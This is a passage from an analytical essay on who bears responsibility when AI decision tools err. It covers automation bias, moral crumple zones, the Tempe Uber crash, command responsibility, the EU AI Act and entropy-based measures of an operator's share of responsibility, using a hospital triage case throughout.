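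A hospital could follow Green's advice cheaply by planting wrong labels in a training exercise and counting how many the nurses catch. If they caught only one in five, the board could no longer claim that a nurse's confirmation protects against most errors, and it would find it hard to justify blaming a nurse who missed one.

Without such a test, nobody can easily say whether automation bias contributed to a particular death. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that calling a decision biased requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and concludes that expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. Researchers avoid this difficulty by planting errors and comparing groups, but a single nurse who confirms a wrong label may have weighed the evidence sensibly and been unlucky.

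Even proof of automation bias would not automatically excuse her. Many drivers are tempted to look at their phones, and we still blame the ones who do. But the more common a weakness is, the more easily a manager can foresee and plan for it.

### Safer decisions with less control

Designers can support an overseer with recommendations, with alerts, or by blocking dangerous actions. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how blocking actions affects people's sense of responsibility. Its 274 participants each watched ten videos of a delivery drone that ran into trouble, such as bad weather. For each one, they had up to seven seconds to choose from a list of six actions. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, so some participants could choose from all six and others from only four, two or one. In the tenth video, every action led to a crash. Participants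 then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

People with only one available action made the best decisions but felt the least responsible. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. People with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how well they chose or how responsible they felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions, so the one-action group felt less responsible without holding the developer more responsible.

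Faas and colleagues describe this as a dilemma. Organisations put a person in charge of a machine partly to prevent harm and partly so that someone will be responsible if harm occurs. Restricting what the person can do may prevent harm, but it also removes the control that made her responsible. In an extreme case, she is there only to take the blame. In their experiment, restrictions improved decisions only when they left no real choice. (Participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, and it would not have saved the drone.)

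Alerts leave the overseer's options open, so they do not raise the same difficulty. Faas and colleagues did not compare different alerts, but the control and epistemic conditions suggest that a nurse who ignores an accurate warning is more to blame than one who never received it, since she had both the power and a reason to act. However, it would be unfair to blame a nurse for ignoring the one real warning among 50 false ones. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* reports that even accurate tools failed to help when they contributed to alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts because there are too many.

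The dilemma is less serious when the restriction removes only bad options. Suppose the triage software stopped anyone from giving a low priority to a patient with dangerously low oxygen. The nurse would lose an option she should never take, but she would still have other decisions to make. Whoever chose the oxygen limit would be responsible for it. Keeping the nurse fully responsible would not justify letting patients die. The hospital does something wrong only if it leaves her with one option and still tells people that she makes the decision.

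The ratings in the experiment also measure how responsible people felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. Nobody could have prevented the final crash, so participants with six actions had no more power over it than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. They may have been thinking of earlier crashes that they had caused by choosing badly. The AI had kept the one-action group from having those crashes.

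### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

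A person who was nearby and got blamed was a moral crumple zone only if she had limited control and people with more control received less blame than they deserved. The postmasters convicted because of Horizon's false figures seem to meet both requirements.

Military analysts who approve targets could be another example. Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that Israeli staff had only seconds to approve each target marked by Lavender. Citing later reporting, they say the military used the system in a way that reflected the level of confidence its commanders had accepted. If so, it would be unfair to blame only the analyst for the kind of mistake those commanders had decided to risk.

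### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not decide legal liability, concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact.

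The Board also criticised Uber for assessing the risks poorly, supervising its drivers ineffectively and doing too little to stop them from becoming complacent. Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed the road away from a crosswalk, as this one did. The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had designed it to wait one second before reacting, in case of a false alarm, so the driver was warned only 0.2 seconds before the crash. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. The Board named Arizona's weak oversight of such tests as another contributing factor.

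The legal consequences were much less evenly spread. Uber settled with the victim's family, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The driver deserves some blame for looking at her phone, so this is only partly a moral crumple zone.

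Convicting only the driver is much harder to defend. Uber's managers knew that a single employee would have to watch a car that mostly drove itself, and they needed no special expertise to predict that this person would get bored. Their decisions also affected every car in the test programme, while hers affected one trip. One explanation is that criminal courts need strong evidence against a particular defendant. A video of a driver looking down is simple evidence, whereas the decision to remove the second employee may have involved many people, none of whom was criminally negligent. The law can therefore produce something like a crumple zone even if nobody is looking for a scapegoat.

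### Whom other people blame

Experiments on public opinion give different results, because participants do not have to choose a single culprit. *In the loop, out of sync* describes two such experiments, both about a fatal triage error. It is an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. It gives few details of the method, and its results are provisional until the full study appears.

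In the first experiment, with 260 participants, the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. Participants blamed her about equally when she was in or on the loop, but much less when she was out of it, by at least 1.39 standard deviations. If the ratings followed a normal curve, the average person in the first two groups blamed her more than about 92% of people in the third did. Ratings for the hospital's IT staff and board also changed when the nurse was out of the loop, though by less, and ratings for the AI system hardly changed.

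It is surprising that people in the loop and on the loop receive similar blame, because Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people consistently blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. We would therefore expect a nurse on the loop who fails to stop a wrong label to be blamed less than a nurse in the loop who approves it. If the similarity holds up, a hospital can't spare its nurses much public blame by letting labels take effect unless someone objects.

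The second experiment, with 520 participants, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing requirements for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but did not blame the nurse any less. The increase was fairly small by the usual conventions, although the abstract calls it pronounced. After allowing for the other factor, whether the system met the requirements explained about 2% of the variation in blame ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board.

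These participants did not blame the nurse less because they also blamed the board. This fits the Tempe investigation better than the Tempe prosecution. If nobody understood the system well enough to warn the nurse about its limits, she had less chance of spotting the error, yet participants blamed her just as much.

It is unclear whether people would react the same way to a real death. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found no empirical study of accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

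### Commanders and the sense of agency

*Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (Oimann and Salatino, 2025) reviews similar research on soldiers to examine whether a commander could be held responsible for an autonomous weapon under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, much as for a human subordinate.

Kneer and Christen gave people in Japan, Germany and the United States Sparrow's example of an autonomous aircraft that commits a war crime. Japanese participants held the commander equally responsible whether he had sent an autonomous aircraft or a human pilot, while German and American participants held him more responsible when he had sent the autonomous one. But in all three countries, the commander received less blame than a human pilot who committed the same crime, so replacing the pilot with a machine did not transfer all of the pilot's blame to the commander. Participants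 were also quite willing to hold the machine morally responsible.

Related studies measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. People tend to underestimate the time between their action and its result, but not when their body is moved for them. Researchers therefore ask participants to estimate this interval and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. With this method, participants can't easily make themselves look good, as they can when asked how responsible they feel.

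In 2018, Caspar and colleagues used this approach to test whether agency passes from the person who receives an order to the person who gives it, and it did not seem to. According to Oimann and Salatino, research by Caspar and colleagues shows that both commanders and subordinates have a weaker sense of agency in a hierarchy. But when commanders rated their own responsibility directly, they gave higher ratings after ordering a robot to act than after ordering a person.

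If responsibility required a strong sense of agency, nobody in an army would be responsible for much. Oimann and Salatino note that we generally hold commanders responsible even though they apparently do not feel responsible. The same is true of a hospital board. Its members may feel no connection to a label that a nurse confirmed at three in the morning, but they bought the tool and decided how many nurses were on duty.

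The findings are more useful as a warning. People who give an order or make a purchase but leave the final act to others could feel that the decision isn't theirs, and may take less care over it. This is a reason to remind board members of their duties before the tool goes into use, but it doesn't excuse them afterwards.

### What blame experiments can prove

Lawyers for the nurse and the board might both want to quote these experiments. Whether they should depends on a dispute that Oimann and Tollon describe over whether being responsible or being held responsible is more basic. People's reactions matter much more if our practice of holding one another responsible is more basic.

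Even on that view, a survey could not settle the nurse's case. Oimann and Tollon give the example of a society in which most people start to hold young children morally responsible. It would be absurd to conclude that the children really were responsible. Philosophers who put the practice first usually reply that a reaction must also be fitting, meaning there must be the right kind of reason for it. The experiments measure how strongly people blame the nurse, but they do not show that this blame is fitting.

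The problem with treating people's blame as proof of responsibility is more obvious when they blame a machine. Kneer and Christen's participants were willing to blame an autonomous weapon, and Faas and colleagues' participants held the AI about as responsible as its developer. If the nurse must be to blame because people blame her, then the tool must be partly to blame too, which hardly any philosopher accepts. Oimann and Tollon suggest that we could dismiss people's reactions to machines as mistakes, accept that we want to punish robots but add that this may mislead us, or find another explanation for the reactions. Each of these replies could also apply to the blame that people direct at the nurse.

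*In the loop, out of sync* makes a more modest claim for its experiments, that people may not comply with rules about responsibility they find arbitrary. This is a fair point about how to explain or introduce a rule. But if people blame the nurse just as much when the system is badly designed, a rule written to match their reactions would make her a moral crumple zone, punished for the designers' failures with public support.

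Experiments on error detection bear more directly on who is responsible, because they help show what an operator should have known. If most very experienced radiologists misread a scan when the screen shows a wrong suggestion, a radiologist who makes the same mistake has probably not fallen below the standard of the profession, though most members of a profession can be careless in the same way. But managers can also learn from the results what to expect. A board that knows about them needs a good reason to have the tool show its label before the nurse has examined the patient.

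## How should responsibility be divided among designers, managers and operators?

A board that knows nurses tend to follow the labels they see is partly responsible when a nurse misses an error. It is harder to say how responsible it is, and for what. People can agree about every fact in the triage case and still seem to disagree about who was responsible, because "responsible" has several meanings.

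### Four meanings of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate these meanings by breaking down the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be an AI system, an individual or an institution, and the occurrence may be an action, an omission or an outcome. Adapting a list by Hart, they distinguish four ways of being responsible:

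- Causal responsibility: the actor was a cause of the occurrence, though not necessarily the only or the most important one.
- Role responsibility: the actor has tasks or duties that come with a job or position.
- Liability: the actor faces a legal sanction for the occurrence.
- Moral responsibility: the actor is the author of the occurrence, or others can fairly blame the actor for it.

The triage tool can have only causal responsibility, while the people involved, and the developer and hospital as institutions, can have all four kinds. But Porter and colleagues think an institution's moral responsibility is just the moral responsibility of its members.

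They count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. This matters when several people fail at once. Suppose the hospital changes a label only if two nurses object to it, and neither objects to the wrong one. Each can truthfully say that her objection would have made no difference, because the other stayed silent. If something were a cause only when the patient would have lived without it, neither nurse's silence would be a cause. But under the hospital's rule, one nurse's silence was enough to keep the label in place. Each silence was therefore a necessary part of a sufficient set, and both were causes of the death.

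It does not follow that both nurses are to blame. Saying "she could have stopped it, so it was her fault" infers blame from causation without an argument, and Porter and colleagues warn that people scapegoat the nearest operator in this way. On their analysis, a person must have had a relevant role to deserve blame, but other conditions apply too, so it is not enough that checking was her job.

An NHS England document advises people who investigate patient safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" entirely because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that investigators can't explain how a patient came to harm without talking about causes. It seems better to keep the word and be clear about what it means.

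The map offers few conclusions by design. A hospital could use it to sort every claim made after the death, but would still have to decide whose contribution mattered most.

### Delegation

Porter, who also led the work on the map, gives a more definite answer in her earlier account of delegation. She argues that the people who make the final decision to build, approve or use an autonomous system must answer for the harm it does as if they had caused it themselves, and that they deserve blame unless they had a good enough reason to impose the risk.

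Porter's argument starts from what it means to delegate. A person who delegates sets a task in motion, has someone or something else do it in her place, and authorises the substitute to act for her. Porter thinks this authorisation makes the delegator responsible, because the substitute then acts in the delegator's name. Setting things in motion is not enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

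This is also Porter's reply to Matthias, who argued that nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for it. Porter sees giving up control as part of delegating. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting no longer chooses the room but still has to answer for the choice. Porter therefore makes an exception to the control and epistemic conditions. People who delegated to a machine can be responsible for a harm even if they could neither control nor foresee it when it happened.

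She gives the example of a woman riding to the supermarket in a self-driving car. A child runs out from behind parked cars, on a street where sunlight through the trees delays the car's sensors. The car signals the woman to take over, but she has too little time, and the car injures the child.

Porter would ask the woman, the regulators and the engineers to justify their separate decisions. The woman would be to blame if she had chosen the car only as a new toy, but perhaps not if she had chosen it to reduce pollution. The regulators would be to blame if they had approved it to show off the country's technology. The engineers would be to blame if they had tested the sensors carelessly, since dappled sunlight is common.

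In the triage case, Porter's account treats the board as the user who delegates, even though the nurse works with the tool. Porter assumes that people delegate voluntarily, and the board chose the tool, while the nurse cannot stop using it. On this account, the board, the developer and any regulator that approved the tool must answer for the death, and the nurse must answer at most for confirming the label.

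The claim that people must answer for the harm as if they had caused it themselves is hard to accept. If your taxi driver runs someone over, nobody would treat you as if you had been at the wheel, even though you started the journey and he was driving on your behalf. Porter could reply that a taxi driver, unlike a machine, can answer for his own driving. But then you would be responsible for the machine's driving mainly because nobody else could be. Lang and colleagues criticise assigning responsibility to a human by elimination in this way.

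A more modest version of her rule avoids the difficulty. The board has to explain why it bought the tool and accept criticism if the explanation is poor, but it has not done the same thing as someone who told a dying man to wait.

### Command responsibility

Armies have a narrower rule. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a military leader can be guilty because of war crimes that subordinates committed, even if the leader did not order them. Oimann and Salatino trace it to several legal texts, including Article 28 of the Statute of the International Criminal Court. Courts have applied the doctrine inconsistently, but in general it has three elements:

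1. The superior had actual control over the subordinate.
2. The superior knew, or had reason to know, of the subordinate's criminal acts.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Command responsibility treats a superior as guilty of an omission, not as if she had fired the shot herself. It is meant partly to make commanders supervise properly.

Without the first two elements, the doctrine could be very harsh. After the Second World War, a military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities his troops had committed in the Philippines. Nobody presented evidence that he had ordered or known about the atrocities, and he said that broken communications had prevented him from controlling his men. Two US Supreme Court justices wrote strong dissents.

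*Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) argues that judges should extend the doctrine of command responsibility to AI systems that recommend targets, which it calls "digital subordinates". Commanders must train their subordinates, intervene before they break the law and discipline them if they do. For an AI system, training would mean designing and testing it so that it distinguishes civilians from combatants. Intervening would mean monitoring the system and being able to override or stop it. Commanders must also seek out reasonably available information, so they could not simply accept the system's recommendations.

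The main attraction of this proposal is its standard of knowledge. Convicting someone of a war crime usually requires proof that they acted purposely or knowingly, but a commander can be guilty if she *should* have known what her subordinates were doing. A prosecutor could rarely prove that a commander wanted a machine to kill civilians, but might prove that she ignored bad test results.

We can judge one of Scharf and Bazzy's own examples without treating the AI tool as a subordinate. In late 2023, the Israeli military used an experimental AI tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander, from his phone calls. The resulting strike killed him and more than 125 civilians. According to the press reports Scharf and Bazzy cite, the military went ahead despite internal warnings that killing him would mean destroying several apartment buildings. If those reports are right, the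 people who approved the strike knew roughly what it would do, and we can judge their decision on that basis.

The word "subordinate" also causes a legal difficulty. Under the doctrine, a superior answers for a subordinate's crime, but a machine can't commit a crime because it lacks the intent that criminal law requires. To apply the doctrine to machines, judges would have to count acts that would have been crimes if a person had done them, which would be a substantial legal change.

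It is also unclear how a commander could "punish" a machine. She can withdraw it, have someone correct it or examine its records to find out what went wrong. These measures serve one purpose of punishment, preventing a repeat, but they do not penalize anyone for what happened. Scharf and Bazzy say that discipline should fall on the humans behind the system, which is sensible. But then the commander is disciplining a programmer or an officer as her subordinate, and treating the machine as equipment they misused.

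Scharf and Bazzy also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort, because they all influence what the system does. This interprets the element of control too broadly. A developer that sold a system two years ago and can't switch it off may have influenced every output, but it no longer controls the system the way a commander controls troops.

Oimann and Salatino raise a different problem. When a soldier commits a crime, the soldier is responsible for the act and the commander for failing to prevent it. If a machine replaces the soldier, the commander is still responsible for using the machine, but nobody is responsible for the act itself. They call this missing share "residual responsibility".

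They also report a reply by the philosophers Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, who see no good reason to measure how much blame there should be by how much a human would have deserved. This reply seems right. When lightning kills someone, we don't look for a person to take the blame a murderer would have deserved.

The doctrine of command responsibility does not apply to hospital boards in their ordinary work, but its elements help show when a board is at fault. The board had control over the tool because it could withdraw it. It knew that some labels would be wrong, but this seems too broad to count as having reason to know, since every general knows that some soldier will eventually commit a crime. A nurse's report of a specific weakness would give the board reason to know, and a board that ignored the report would be responsible for the next death caused by that weakness.

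Calling a machine a "subordinate" could make it easier for superiors to escape blame. Oimann and Salatino worry that superiors may shift blame onto the machine, and that this option may lead them to use machines too much.

### Human-machine collaboration

The philosopher Sven Nyholm, one of Lang's co-authors, doubts that such machines act on their own. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), he argues that self-driving cars and military robots are better understood as collaborating with people, who start, supervise and manage what the machines do. The machines may have a fairly sophisticated kind of agency, but they exercise it under human authority. Nyholm therefore looks for responsibility among the people in charge, and thinks there is much less room for responsibility gaps than many writers fear.

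There are also practical reasons to think of people and machines as working together. Lang and colleagues mention tests in which a Google system for reading mammograms did better than American radiologists on average, but missed some cancers that all six radiologists in the test had found.

Collaborating with a machine can be a reason to hold someone less responsible for an error. Lang and colleagues imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than his is highly confident that it is benign. He has disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. If he had worked alone, he would have stood by his diagnosis. Lang and colleagues find it strange to say that his collaboration with the system makes him responsible for the whole error, since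 people who work together usually share responsibility.

Nyholm's view also needs to specify which human is in charge. The nurse confirms the tool's labels, but she did not choose it, can't correct it and has 10 hours to do 12 hours of checking, so she supervises it in little more than name. A better reading of Nyholm's view for the triage case is that supervising the tool means deciding where and how it works, which makes the board the supervisor. The nurse would still have to intervene when a patient was obviously ill, and the board would be responsible for relying on her to catch the less obvious cases.

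### Shared responsibilization

Lang and colleagues accept that some responsibility gaps remain in medicine and propose that people fill them voluntarily. They borrow the word "responsibilization" from John Danaher. In their version, it means taking on some moral responsibility for something without being to blame for it. They divide this responsibility between the makers and users of a medical AI system.

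The developers, and the company they work for, would be responsible for anticipating the system's errors and for preventing an error from happening again. The hospital and its clinical staff would be responsible for explaining the system's recommendations to patients and for dealing with the harm afterwards. The radiologist might tell the patient that he had relied on a system that rarely makes mistakes, that this had caused grave harm, and that he was sorry. The hospital might cover the family's losses even if it did not regard the error as malpractice. (Whether it should have to pay without being at fault is a separate question.)

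Taking responsibility should also lead to changes. In 2012, a New York City hospital mistakenly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis shortly afterwards. The hospital then introduced extra checklists for staff to complete before sending a patient home. Lang and colleagues think the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients.

Some people would say there is nothing left to take responsibility for. Buyers often accept a batch of goods in which up to, say, 2.5% are defective, and by that standard a triage tool that gets 1.7% of its low-priority labels wrong has not failed. Lang and colleagues reply that this argument assumes without proof that meeting an accepted standard is enough to make using the tool morally permissible.

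Lang and colleagues' main reason for taking responsibility is that the people who made and bought the system knew it would sometimes be wrong without anyone being able to say why. They knowingly accepted a risk of harm, even though they did not intend it. Lang and colleagues also think that refusing responsibility would be bad for people's characters. Developers might become callous about the harm their products do, and clinicians might start to approve recommendations without thinking.

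They describe this as "forced supererogation", a term from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. A supererogatory act goes beyond duty, and normally a person can decline to do it without doing anything wrong. In a forced case, the only alternative is wrong, although the person is not to blame for choosing it. On this view, a developer that refuses to take responsibility acts wrongly, but nobody may blame it. This is puzzling, because the patient's family might reasonably ask what it adds to call the refusal wrong if they may not blame the developer for it.

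Lang and colleagues consider the objection that they put the radiologist in an unfair double bind, because he arguably ought to follow the more accurate system but must then take responsibility when it is wrong. They accept that such cases are harsh, but point out that sharing the responsibility reduces the burden on any one person.

Sharing responsibility helps the radiologist more than the nurse. Lang and colleagues group the hospital with its staff when dividing responsibility, but only the board bought the tool. Their main reason for sharing therefore applies to the board and the developer, and hardly to the nurse. She might still be the right person to speak to the family, because she was there, but the hospital should also make its own apology.

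The developer's share of the responsibility is more helpful to the nurse. The developer can't predict which labels will be wrong, so being responsible for anticipating errors can only mean making them rarer or easier to find. For example, flagging the most doubtful labels would leave the nurse far less to check.

### When too many people are responsible

Under most of these proposals, several people are responsible. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener thinks this is the real difficulty, and claims that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few.

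In a hospital, many people and organizations can share responsibility for a machine's error. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, discuss a "digital tumor board", software that scores possible treatments for breast cancer. The candidates for moral responsibility include its developers, the company that supplies it, the hospital and even the people whose data it uses. The law can add to the confusion. In German hospitals, the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may be legally responsible for a poor outcome, depending on their contracts.

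Kiener's claim concerns an abundance of responsibility, in which several people meet the conditions for responsibility and it is difficult to deal with them all. This differs from the problem of many hands, in which nobody is clearly at fault. The case is one of abundance if the developer, the board and the nurse were all plainly careless, and one of many hands if each fell only slightly short. The family might not notice the difference, because in both cases each party can blame the other two.

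Kiener's claim is much less convincing if applied to blame when everyone took due care. Several people may then have to explain what they did, but that does not make them guilty.

The number of responsible people can also affect how careful they are. Bleher and Braun mention the bystander effect, in which nobody feels responsible enough to act. Suppose the developer, the board and the nurse each catch half of all errors, and their checks work independently. Only one error in eight gets past all three. But if each relies on the others and catches only one in five, about 51% of errors get through, slightly more than the 50% that one careful checker would miss alone.

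The experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* suggest that blame does not have to shrink when people share it. Two people who each expect full blame have as much reason to be careful as one person acting alone. Carelessness is more likely when people expect only a small share of the blame or think that someone else is doing the checking.

In Porter's view, people who played a larger part in the decision bear more of the blame, which is a partial answer. She admits that the injured child's mother would take little comfort from hearing that three groups of people were all responsible, but if their shares of the blame are unequal, the mother at least knows whom to question first. Unequal shares may not motivate anyone in advance, though, because people won't know how large their share is until somebody has been hurt. Giving each party a task that nobody else is doing is a better way to motivate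 them. Bleher and Braun make a related point when they describe responsibility gaps as the result of badly managed diffusion of responsibility.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, describe how the European Union's AI Act divides oversight of high-risk systems among the provider, the deployer and the people whom the deployer appoints as overseers. High-risk systems include those used to triage emergency patients, where the provider is the developer, the deployer is the hospital and the overseer is the nurse.

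Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider must identify suitable oversight measures before the system goes into service, and may build them in or leave the deployer to implement them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard it and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

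These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The Act is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it does not directly settle who is liable for harm. But people can cite its requirements after harm occurs. If the hospital never trained the nurse, for example, the family could identify that as the board's failure without relying on a theory of delegation.

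This division is weak because the provider makes most of the decisions about oversight without knowing where the system will be used. The provider might decide that a confirm button is enough because it does not know that one nurse will have to confirm 120 low-priority labels in a shift. Corrêa and colleagues point out that the Act does not require the provider and the deployer to cooperate on oversight before the system is first used. The provider must monitor the system once it is on the market and can learn from deployers then, but patients may already have been harmed. Corrêa and colleagues recommend that the two discuss oversight before first use.

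They also criticise the Act for concentrating on technical measures and not explicitly requiring organisational ones. This could put too much burden on the appointed overseers, whom they call "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain". They argue that the deployer should work out and test the oversight tasks before assigning them. A hospital that did this with the triage tool would find that checking every low-priority label takes longer than a shift.

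If courts and regulators decide that "necessary support" includes time, a hospital that expects one nurse to check every label breaks the law. It could hardly argue that it can't afford the checks when they are worth far more than they cost. If a short course and a help line are enough, the hospital could comply while leaving her with an impossible job.

Guidance on the EU's older data protection law sets a slightly higher standard for human review. It treats oversight as meaningful only if the reviewer has "the authority and competence to change the decision", and calls anything less a token gesture. But it also doesn't mention whether the reviewer must have enough time.

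### The proposals applied to the triage case

| Proposal | Whom it names | For what | Does it ease the Source of the Error Problem? | Does it ease the Demandingness Problem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The map of Porter and colleagues | Everyone involved, with the tool as a cause only | Causing the death, having a duty, being liable or deserving blame, considered separately | Partly, because it stops people from treating the last cause as the culprit | No |
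| Porter's delegation account | The developer, the board and any regulator that approved the tool | Deciding to rely on the tool, and the death that resulted | Yes, if authorising the tool makes them answerable for its errors | Partly, because the nurse has less to answer for but just as many labels to check |
| Command responsibility, by analogy | The board | Failing to act when it had reason to know of a dangerous weakness | Partly, because it covers repeated errors but not the first surprise | Partly, because the board has to deal with known weaknesses |
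| Nyholm's human-machine collaboration | Whoever supervises the tool, which is best understood as the board | The results of the joint work | Partly, because it denies that the tool acted alone | Only if the supervisor is not the nurse |
| Shared responsibilization | The developer, and the hospital with its staff | The developer for anticipating and correcting errors, the hospital for explaining them and dealing with the harm | Partly, because people answer for the death without being to blame | Partly, if the developer flags doubtful labels |
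| Kiener's claim of abundance | Everyone who meets the conditions for responsibility | Their own contributions | Yes, if several people were at fault | No, and it may get worse if each relies on the others to check |
| The AI Act | The developer, the hospital and the nurse | Designing for oversight, staffing and supporting it, and carrying it out | Only a little, because it assigns duties and not blame | Yes, if "necessary support" includes time |

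Delegation and command responsibility can be reconciled over the first death, because having to answer for a decision is different from being guilty of an omission. Porter would make the board answer for an error it had no specific reason to expect, though the board would not be guilty under a rule modelled on command responsibility. The board could owe the first patient's family a full explanation of why it bought the tool, and deserve blame only if it left the tool unchanged and a second patient died in the same way.

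## Can each party's share of responsibility be calculated?

If people who played a larger part in a decision deserve more of the blame, as Porter thinks, we need a way to calculate how large each person's part was. Researchers have tried to do this with information theory, which can measure how much an operator changes a machine's decisions, and with game theory, which can identify who could have prevented an outcome.

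### How much the operator changes

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure causal responsibility, meaning how much a person actually contributes to what happens.

Their measure uses entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty about something, in bits. The entropy of the nurse's choice is 1 bit if she is equally likely to mark a patient as low priority or urgent, and 0 if we already know what she will choose. For a choice X whose options have probabilities p(x), the entropy is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). The conditional entropy H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains about X once we know Y.

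For cases in which a machine and an operator both sort things into two classes, Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, define the operator's responsibility as:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here X is the operator's choice and Y is the machine's classification. The result is the fraction of the uncertainty about her choices that remains after we have seen the machine's labels. It is 0 if the labels completely determine what she does and 1 if they have no bearing on it. (The paper also writes the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), apparently a misprint for H(X,Y) − H(Y). The two are equal in the next example.)

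Suppose a triage tool labels half of all patients as low priority. If the nurse always agrees, we can predict her decision exactly from the label, so H(X|Y) is 0 and so is her share. Now suppose she has a 10% chance of reversing any label, at random. Then H(X|Y) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. She still marks half the patients as low priority, so H(X) is 1 bit and her share is about 0.47.

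She has added no skill. If the tool is right about 95% of patients, her random changes make her right about only 86%. If she reversed every label, she would get nearly every patient wrong, but her share would fall back to 0 because the label would again determine her choice.

In the triage case, a nurse who found and corrected one of the two errors every shift, and changed nothing else, would have a share of about 0.04, while a nurse who reversed 10% of all labels at random would have a share of about 0.48. The measure captures how much an operator influences the decisions, not whether her influence is good or bad.

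Douer and Meyer could reply that their theoretical version of the measure assumes a perfectly rational operator, who would depart from the machine's advice only when her own information justified it, never at random. A high share would then mean that she had something useful to add. But this version measures only how much she should influence the decisions. To measure how much she actually does, we have to use her real choices, and then random changes count as much as sensible ones.

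### The experiments with students

Douer and Meyer tested the measure on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who played factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and had to decide whether it was a good or defective item. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped. A coloured light showed a classification system's result for the same item. Students won or lost points for each answer and immediately found out whether they were right.

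The researchers made the lengths overlap more for half the students, so that these students were less accurate on their own. Every student did 100 trials with each of two systems, which classified 69% and 87% of items correctly. Afterwards, the students rated statements about how much they had relied on the system and whether they could have done as well without it. The researchers combined these ratings into a score for felt responsibility.

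| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | More accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | More accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The students felt more responsible when their measured share was larger, and how responsible they felt depended mostly on how good they thought the system was. But the statements they rated were about their contribution to the decisions, so the ratings do not show whether they would have felt guilty about a mistake.

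The predictions were fairly close except when a less accurate student used the more accurate system. These students should have followed the system almost all the time, but they overestimated their own ability. Their extra "responsibility" consisted largely of mistakes, and they did worse than if they had ignored the rectangles and copied the light. They relied on the system too little, which is the opposite of automation bias, perhaps partly because the stakes were low and they could see how often they were right.

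In a second experiment, Douer and Meyer gave 30 less accurate students two systems that were equally good at telling defective items from good ones but had different cut-offs. One used the cut-off that suited the students' scoring system. The other used a cut-off that flagged 99.6% of the defective items but also 65% of the good ones. The model predicted that the students' share of responsibility would be 12% with the first system and 73% with the second, and their actual shares were 43% and 85%. A developer can therefore greatly increase an operator's share by changing the cut-off, even if the operator is no more skilled.

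Across the six combinations of student and system in the two experiments, the correlation between predicted and measured shares was 0.98. Predicted and measured shares therefore rose and fell together, but two of the six predictions were still wrong by more than 30 percentage points.

### From averages to a single death

The entropy measure cannot help the dead patient's family, who want to know about one label. Douer and Meyer say it averages over many decisions and does not assess responsibility for a particular past event. It also assumes that the operator's behaviour is stable, so it does not directly apply to a nurse who gets more tired during her shift.

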